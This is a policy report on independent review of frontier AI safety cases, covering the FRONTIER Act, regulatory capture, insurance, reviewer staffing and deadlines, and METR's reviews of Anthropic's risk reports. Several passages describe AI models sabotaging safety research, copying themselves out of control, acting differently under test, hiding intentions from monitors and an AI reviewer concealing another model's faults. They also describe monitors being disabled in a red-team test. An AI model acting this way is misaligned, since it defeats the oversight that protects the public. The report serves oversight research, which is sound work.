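Private evaluators' methods are still immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Demand for evaluators is growing anyway. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but that legislators are still learning what evaluators' work involves.

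Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not have to hire an evaluator until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first one with room for a client. If officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed a firm the next day, developers could wait about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one. The first report might come six months later. If no firm qualified, the requirement would never take effect.

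The bill would override state laws on the same subjects much sooner. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the market will take years to set up while the states lose their powers immediately (ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). The sponsors list the California, New York and Illinois laws among the laws they mean to displace (the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Illinois might be unable to enforce its audit requirement for a year or more while no federal evaluator was at work.

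The licensing office could also be a bottleneck. The bill creates the under secretary's post in its list of definitions and lets the commerce secretary fill it. It requires the office to write three sets of rules within 180 days but provides no budget, and the fees the office can collect cover only the cost of registering developers. The June draft would have given this work to CAISI, which already tests models, and increased its funding. Congress could add money separately, but moving the work to a new office without funding looks worse than the June plan.

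Trahan signalled in June that the sponsors were open to revisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026), and the July bill would override fewer state laws than the draft. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how many licensed evaluators there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry. Congress would learn from these reports if the market was failing, but the reports would not provide anyone to do the assessments.

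AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Congress should make that change and fund CAISI to carry out the assessments itself until there are enough private evaluators.

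## How could the reviewer be captured, and what prevents it?

A captured reviewer serves politicians or the companies it oversees, instead of the public. A developer can influence a reviewer by paying it, offering its staff jobs or controlling what it learns. A government can pressure it to favour or punish a particular company.

The best evidence on preventing capture comes from factories in India, where auditors became much more honest once the factories stopped choosing and paying them and independent engineers began rechecking their work. Similar reforms would help with frontier AI, but they would not stop a minister from misusing the power to reject a safety case.

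### Capture must be shown

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which officials design and run mainly for its benefit. Established companies particularly want the government to keep out new competitors. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938. Companies can get such rules because each gains a lot from them, while each voter loses too little to notice.

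For frontier AI, the theory predicts that the leading developers will ask for licensing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. David Sacks made roughly this objection to licensing in 2026, and Sam Altman's request for a licensing agency in 2023 seems to fit the prediction.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) replied in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars had been diagnosing capture too easily. They want anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and helped cause it. Evidence that the industry benefits isn't enough, because a rule can benefit both a company and the public. By this standard, Altman's request shows that one company wanted licensing, but not that licensing would harm the public.

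They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the regulation's benefits. They suspect weak capture is common. Weak capture is a reason to repair a regulator rather than abolish it, so the risk of capture does not by itself justify leaving the decision to developers.

### How a developer could influence its reviewer

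The most obvious way to capture a reviewer is through money. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose and pay their own evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping".

The prospect of a job in industry can also influence reviewers, though the evidence is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at a US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills. Frontier AI looks more like the patent case, because a government expert on AI and biological weapons may have only a handful of possible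 private employers and may be reviewing all of them.

A developer can also mislead an honest reviewer by controlling what information the reviewer receives, as when Boeing's employees did not tell the FAA about the test pilot's slow reaction. Or it can overwhelm the reviewer with technical material. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because innovation is fast and the industry has an information advantage and concentrated resources.

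Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs that companies were swamping officials with evidence. They studied 2,664 comments on AI policy that companies, universities, campaigners and others had sent to American agencies. If companies were doing this, their comments should have cited more evidence, but businesses cited less than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

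This is mildly reassuring about public comments, but the study could not cover private meetings, and citations don't measure influence. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study. Fifteen said the industry exerts influence by setting the agenda, and nine said it does so by managing information. These are expert opinions, not proof of capture. Still, a safety case review is more vulnerable to capture than a public consultation, because universities and campaigners can't supply rival evidence about a model that only the developer has.

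### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator.

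Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In 2009 they randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

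- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

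Auditors reported that 93 per cent of the plants that kept the old system met the limit for airborne particles. When engineers rechecked the plants, 59 per cent of the readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely placed a plant within the limit, and many of the invented figures were just below it.

The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

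Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers think those readings were genuine.

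Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator rarely cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it for a small violation, so an honest report put only the dirtiest plants at much risk of a penalty. The FRONTIER Act could have the same weakness, because a developer could reject an evaluator's honest criticism without penalty.

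The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### From 473 factories to five developers

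Under the FRONTIER Act, the reviewed company would choose and pay its reviewer, and the main penalty for a bad review would be the loss of the reviewer's licence. The old system in Gujarat had the same two features. The threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest there, although officials rarely had the evidence to carry it out.

Random assignment would probably achieve less in AI than in Gujarat, where there were hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so an auditor had little reason to please any particular plant. If there were three evaluators for five developers, each evaluator would soon work with every developer again and so have a reason to stay on good terms with all of them. Evaluators would also need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

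Rechecking would work for some parts of a safety case. For example, government scientists could rerun Model A's laboratory test. But unlike the engineers in Gujarat, they would have no agreed legal limit to compare the result with. Bonuses for accuracy could therefore reward only the parts of the review that have a right answer, and evaluators might neglect the rest.

The small number of developers makes rechecking easier. Five developers with a review every six months would produce ten reports a year, so officials could repeat the most important tests from every report, instead of from a random fifth of them. The Gujarat experiment is a strong reason to stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators, but a legislature can't use it to estimate how much more honest the reviews would become.

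### Insurers instead of auditors

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, compares evaluators with the credit-rating agencies of the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities shopped for favourable ratings, and agencies competed for their business by being lenient.

Weil doubts that government licensing would prevent this, because officials may lack the expertise to recognise a lenient evaluator. That is somewhat too pessimistic, since officials can recheck a few important tests even if they can't do the whole review.

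His alternative is to make developers carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay the claims, so it would have a financial reason to assess the danger accurately. It could hire the same specialists an evaluator would and make cover conditional on safety improvements. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. If the law required developers to have insurance to operate and no insurer would cover one of them, insurers would in effect have rejected its safety case.

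Insurers have supported safety testing in other industries. In 1894 fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they would have to pay if faulty electrical equipment burned down buildings. American car insurers fund an institute that rates car safety.

However, some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. One difficulty is that thousands of businesses rely on a few models, so a single fault could lead to many claims at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that standard policy forms now let American insurers exclude generative AI.

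The history of cyber insurance is also a problem for Weil's argument. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks that would have let insurers make their customers safer. Weil replies that insurers have covered satellites and nuclear reactors without a record of past losses, and that they can charge more when a risk is unclear. Mandatory cover would also give them more power to demand information.

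Insurers would still need someone to examine the models. According to a Fortune article (2026), independent evaluation will probably develop first and make insurance possible. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* argues that insurers can't price these risks until government sets clear liability standards. Fathom promotes licensed evaluators, so it has an interest in making that argument, but insurers do need to know what they might have to pay for.

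### Who pays for a catastrophe?

Insurance works worst for the disasters that safety cases are mainly about. Suppose an insurer covers Model A for up to $10 billion, and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer can't lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. Even if it judged the risk perfectly, its premium would reflect about 1 per cent of the expected damage.

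Weil accepts this limit and writes that, for such extreme risks, insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't cover.

The developer would have to pay for losses beyond its insurance cover until it ran out of money, and victims would bear the rest unless taxpayers helped. Weil suggests making all frontier developers contribute after a catastrophe, as American reactor operators must after a serious nuclear accident. Each company would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. The government could also share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism, but the law caps total terrorism payouts at $100 billion a year, and Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

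AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. This would guarantee that the money is available, but only up to the amount invested.

Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses reduce catastrophic risks. This argument is plausible for measures such as better monitoring and stronger containment, which could also have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It is less convincing for a filter that stops Model A from helping someone make a pathogen. Such a filter might not prevent any ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little reason to demand it.

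Mandatory insurance would therefore be a useful addition to review by evaluators, especially for cyberattacks and software failures, but it should not replace that review.

### What each remedy would prevent

| Remedy | Main route it closes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by lot | Money, because developers can't shop for a lenient evaluator | A small group of evaluators keeps meeting the same developers |
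| Pooled fees | Money, because no developer can withhold payment | Whoever controls the pool can put pressure on evaluators |
| Cooling-off periods | Careers | Fewer experts may be willing to become reviewers |
| Published reasons | Politics, and partly information | Officials or developers may keep the key evidence secret |
| Second reviews | Information, if the second reviewer gathers its own evidence | Two reviewers can miss the same fault if they read the same file |

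These remedies work best together. Duflo and colleagues explain that paying auditors from a central fund would not stop plants from looking for lenient ones if plants could still choose their auditors. If the fee were too low, randomly assigned auditors could not afford to take the measurements, and without rechecks a plant could secretly pay its auditor.

A cooling-off period should apply in both directions. Notified bodies already have one for assessors who used to work for a manufacturer. An AI reviewer should also have to wait before joining a developer she has reviewed, and the pool could pay her during that time. Anthropic suggests that evaluators disclose any shares they own. Banning them from owning shares in a developer under review would be safer, because disclosing a large shareholding doesn't remove the temptation to protect its value.

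Anthropic also proposes that evaluators publish a review of each risk report, saying where they disagree with the developer and whether its redactions were appropriate. Evaluators would generally be free to publish their concerns, except for confidential information. Outside experts could then notice, for example, that nobody had tested Model A with web search. But a published review would not reveal a test result that the developer had hidden from the evaluator, so evaluators also need direct access to the developer's records and staff.

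### Protecting a company the government dislikes

Political misuse can be as harmful as industry influence. After the Fable 5 order in June 2026, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observed that it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or trying to crush a company it disliked. Courts and the public can rarely establish an official's motives, so a good design should limit the damage a badly motivated official can do.

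Under licensing, officials can hurt a disfavoured company by not answering its application. A duty to accept any case that meets the requirements, as in Australia's offshore rules, gives some protection against an unfair refusal. A regulator with broader discretion, such as Britain's ONR, could more easily disguise a political refusal as a technical one.

The FRONTIER Act's stop orders expire, which helps, but the commerce secretary, a political appointee, would control both the order and the hearing. Licensed evaluators are further from politics, but the under secretary who licenses them is also a political appointee and could threaten an evaluator that cleared a company officials disfavor. Compulsory insurance has a similar weakness if officials can set a different minimum cover for each developer, so the law should set the minimum by a formula.

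Anthropic's draft bill is the safest design for a disfavoured developer because it requires a judge's prior approval, but that also makes it slow in an emergency. For imminent risks, Anthropic's June framework includes a better compromise, a temporary restriction that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

The framework's rule that equally capable models be treated equally would also help. A legislature could strengthen it by requiring officials to test comparable models before issuing an order or, in an emergency, within a few days afterward. In June, such tests would have quickly shown whether weaker models could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5. The rule would give less protection to the developer of the most capable model, because there might be no comparable model to test.

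A government can also favour a company by approving a weak safety case. The company won't complain, and its rivals may not know what evidence it submitted. Officials should publish their reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and an independent reviewer should recheck a random sample of approvals so that the government can't exempt the companies it favours.

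## Do reviewers have the people and the time to find a flaw?

Reviewers usually lack the people and the time to find a flaw before a model's release. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it in February 2026. METR found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments about that model, but its review started six days after the release and took weeks.

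More money would solve part of the problem. By a rough calculation, reviewing five developers thoroughly would take about 40 specialists, which a government could afford. Finding those people and getting them inside the companies early enough would be harder.

### What a reviewer has to do

A reviewer of Model A would have to repeat the laboratory test with web search and the other tools customers will have, try to get past the filters, and ask the testers what else they left out. She would then have to judge whether the results, if all correct, support the developer's conclusion.

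A reviewer could repeat a developer's test with little more than access to the model. To check the rest of the safety case, she would need answers from employees and records that companies normally keep secret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company trained its models, how it allocates computing power and how it makes decisions about safety. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, while the UK's AI Security Institute and the US's CAISI need the developer's consent.

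A reviewer who receives only a finished model can't answer some questions. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) warned that further training might simply teach models to evade the company's monitoring. It wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

Existing tests are also becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. According to a blog post about Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models now do so well on the company's best tests of these abilities that the results no longer show the models' limits. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to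 notice for eleven months, and an outside reviewer with a week would probably have missed it too.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Anthropic argued in a report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes an outside review of that argument.

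METR received the full text on 11 February, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. It also saw a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a draft review after two weeks. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR submitted an updated review on 4 March.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major disagreements with the reasoning. One concerned tests in which Anthropic gave the model opportunities to misbehave. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and METR thought Anthropic had not investigated this enough.

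The other was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the model's system card, three of them had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

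METR could find that flaw by comparing two public documents, without running the model. It learned of other problems only because it could ask questions. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives that might teach a model to seek power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4 per cent of the environments. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those environments themselves, which substantially reduced METR's concern.

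After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The review therefore improved the argument, but it doesn't show that METR could have decided before release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer deciding before release doesn't have.

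Anthropic could also veto publication of the review because the process was still a pilot. It did not use the veto, and METR rephrased one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

An earlier case shows why reviewers should question a company's answers. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether it had put training pressure on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first called the pressure negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that its answer might be wrong and revised parts of its report.

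METR had also planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It had interviewed only one by the time it finished, ten weeks after it began.

### Later reviews have been more critical

In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic document, the February risk report's section on AI that automates research. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR agreed with the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

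Under a licensing system, that finding would have been a good reason to return the safety case for more work. But Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months by then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the findings did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model.

METR got closer access that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

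The work led to two publications on 5 November. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company would want to know that promptly, but METR published it sixteen weeks after 15 July.

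When the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of it, though it could have. METR had access through a voluntary arrangement with the company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the evidence for them. A regulator that relied on METR's work would need the unredacted version.

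### How long reviewers get before a release

Outside reviewers have usually had much less time before a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects published figures, some of which are in the table. miclchen used an AI model for the research and then spot-checked it. SecureBio, in the last row, tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Reviewer | Time for testing |
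|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. None of the reviewers in the table had that long.

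The British institute had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but these figures don't show a steady fall in testing times. METR's time rose from six days with o1-preview in 2024 to three weeks with GPT-5 a year later, and developers often don't publish how long outside testers had.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model anyway, as the law allowed. If the law had required a favourable finding from Apollo, Anthropic would have had to delay the release.

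### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

Most proposals would give reviewers more time than they get now. Reviewers would have up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409, 45 days' notice under Plummer's scheme for resident examiners, and 90 days under the 2024 Senate bill.

Even 30 days would be much better than three days, but long reviews are hard to fit in when developers release models so often. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a 90-day review that began the day Opus 4.5 went on sale would still have been under way when its successor came out.

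Deadlines may also affect how well reviewers decide. The best-known evidence comes from American drug approval. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which aims to finish reviews by set dates. In 1997 Congress shortened the target for a standard review to 10 months and kept the 6-month target for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). If the FDA misses a target, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides.

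Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, studied approval times for all the drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that the FDA approved many drugs right before its review deadlines, and that these drugs more often had safety problems later, including withdrawals from the market and changes to warning labels (Harvard Gazette, 2008).

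The FDA denied that deadline pressure was linked to safety problems, according to Pink Sheet's *Drug Review*. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions clustered just before deadlines. In reply, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, criticised the 2012 paper's analysis of the link between deadlines and safety.

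The claim that decisions bunch up before deadlines is easier to accept than the claim that haste made those decisions worse. Difficult applications take longest to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline. They may also be more likely to involve a hidden danger, however carefully the FDA works in the final weeks. Carpenter's finding is therefore a reason for caution about deadlines, but a legislature can't use it to estimate how much harm a 30-day limit on AI reviews would do.

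A deadline should at least not reward a developer for answering slowly. The clock could stop while the reviewer waits for information, and the reviewer could get an extension by publicly explaining why it needs one. The agency should publish how many approvals it gives in the last few days before a deadline and recheck some of those cases first.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose there are five frontier developers, and each releases four models a year that need a full review. That makes 20 safety cases.

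METR's two and a half people at Anthropic worked for about eleven weeks, or roughly 27 reviewer-weeks, mainly on how AI was speeding up research. A complete safety case would cover several risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It therefore seems reasonable to assume 80 reviewer-weeks for each case, about three times as much. If a reviewer spends 40 weeks a year on cases and the rest on training, leave and other work, the calculation is:

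20 cases × 80 reviewer-weeks ÷ 40 weeks per reviewer = 40 reviewers

A team of 20 could finish one case in four weeks, so 40 reviewers could work on two cases at a time. That would be enough if developers spread their releases evenly over the year. If all five submitted a model each in the same month, the last model would wait eight weeks for its review to begin and get a decision after twelve.

Suppose half the reviewers are missing. The remaining 20 can finish only ten of the 20 cases submitted each year, so ten are still waiting when the year ends. A developer that submits a model at that point will wait a year for its review to start, and the queue keeps growing. If the law lets a model go on sale when the reviewers miss their deadline, about half the models will go on sale without a completed review.

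The agency's managers could avoid a backlog by giving each case 40 reviewer-weeks instead of 80. The agency would then meet every deadline, and outsiders might not notice that its reviewers had stopped repeating tests or interviewing staff. A legislature should therefore require the agency to report how much work it puts into each case as well as how quickly it decides.

The estimate depends heavily on how much work a case takes. Apollo Research plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly act against their developers' intentions. If all six work full time, that is about 100 reviewer-weeks on one type of risk. At that rate, three types of risk would take 300 reviewer-weeks per case, and the agency would need 150 people. But reviewers could probably assess a slightly improved model faster than an entirely new one.

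### Money and experts

If each reviewer cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, 40 of them would cost $20 million a year. That is more than CAISI's entire budget of $15 million but very little for the AI industry. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, an average of at least $200 million a year each.

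A public agency would also have to compete with those companies for staff. OpenAI recently chose Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of four outside assessors. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Public bodies also rely on some of the same outside experts. METR is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, while also assessing Anthropic and OpenAI. If all four needed a review in the same month, METR might not have enough people. Counting each arrangement as separate capacity would overstate how many reviewers are available.

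### Starting earlier and staying inside

Reviewers could save time by starting while the developer is still training the model. In November 2026, OpenAI said it intended to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run so far, including intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed limits. If METR found a problem early enough, OpenAI could fix the training instead of adding a filter at the end.

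The company might change the model after the review, so the reviewers would need to do a short final check of the version that customers will use. Reviewers who have spent months suggesting improvements might also be reluctant to reject the result.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically looks much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessing one model at its release. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026, in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It could study their best internal models and unpublished information about how the companies used them. A periodic review can cover internal use, but it could miss a model that a company develops and releases between two reviews.

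Permanent access would help reviewers find flaws. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Reviewers who work inside a company can find faults that are hard to see from outside. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher at Anthropic tested the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher acted as a hostile model might, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so a current model would find it very hard to do the same.

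The main danger of voluntary access is that the company sets the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators employee-level access.

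These limits are tolerable in a voluntary pilot, but a reviewer whose report can stop a release needs a legal right of access that the company can't withdraw after an unfavorable report. The reviewer should also be able to give the decision-maker all its findings.

### Borrowing people and using AI

Governments already fund research centres that could supply some of the missing experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute act as assessors under the executive order. These centres have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

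Outside assessors could also catch mistakes by the director of the National Security Agency, who sets the order's standard for covered models and applies it. But they would add another step to a 30-day review. The proposal still includes this step because the centres already work under contract with the Defense Department.

Developers could also lend engineers to the agency. These engineers would know the latest methods, but they would be reviewing an industry they expected to return to, which is one way regulators get captured. They should at least not review cases involving their own employer or its closest competitors. With only five developers, that might leave them few cases to work on.

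Countries could also divide the work. The British institute and CAISI both tested Opus 4.6 shortly before its release. In a similar case, one could focus on cyberattacks and the other on biology, and they could share results. But a mistake by the biology team would then mislead both countries. A government can also cut off its partners, as the United States did in June with its order against Anthropic. Each country would therefore need enough of its own experts to repeat the most important tests.

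AI can help reviewers with the reading. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, and a model could compare its claims with earlier documents and point out contradictions like the one in the staff survey. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could analyse or summarise material too sensitive to show an auditor directly.

An AI reviewer might, however, miss faults it shares with the model under review, or even hide that model's faults. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to grade some of its tests of Opus 4.6. METR recommended using several different AI models for important reviews and having people check their judgements. The agency should also pay for its own computing and use at least one model from a company with no stake in the decision.

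## What follows in law when a safety case is rejected?

A reviewer's finding that a safety case is flawed has no legal force by itself. The law determines what the developer must then stop doing, how it can challenge the decision and who pays if people get hurt. Legislatures have settled little of this for frontier AI.

An American statute that let officials refuse a model would probably survive a constitutional challenge if it had clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. After an accident, an accepted safety case should count in the developer's favour, but victims should still be able to sue.

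### What has to stop

Suppose a regulator rejects the safety case for Model A because the model solves 55 per cent of the laboratory problems with web search. By then the developer may have a new version ready for release, engineers who use the model every day, and thousands of paying customers. A decision that covers only the new release would let the engineers and customers keep using the old version.

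Stopping internal use matters most if the danger is that a model will escape or sabotage its successor. An order under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, could stop internal use too, but it would not automatically cover a successor whose training code Model A had written. The commerce secretary could add that successor to the order, but would first have to know it existed.

The European Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model applies to the European market. It is much less clear whether the Commission could stop a company from using a model only internally.

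Cutting off existing customers requires more care. A hospital may have built Model A into the software that sorts its patients' records, and switching the model off overnight could harm patients. An order under the House bill must include a timetable, so the secretary could give the hospital two weeks to find a replacement.

American officials must generally follow more procedure to revoke a company's permission than to refuse it in the first place. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. (Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development.) A statute could make acceptance last only while the assumptions in the safety case hold. If somebody then bypassed Model A's filters, the developer could hardly claim a permanent right to sell the model.

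### How a developer can challenge the decision

Some appeals reopen the facts, while others only check whether officials acted lawfully. In 2013 a British inspector decided that corrosion had made the helideck stairways unsafe on a North Sea oil platform run by Chevron, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed on the facts and had the metal tested, and nearly all of it passed. The inspector argued that the tribunal should ignore evidence that nobody had on the day of the notice. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in 2018, and Chevron won.

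If Parliament created a similar appeal for AI, the developer of Model A could rerun the laboratory test and show the tribunal the new result. That seems fairest when the dispute is about a measurement. Without such an appeal, the developer could only seek judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the decision was lawful, rational and procedurally fair, but not whether the model is safe.

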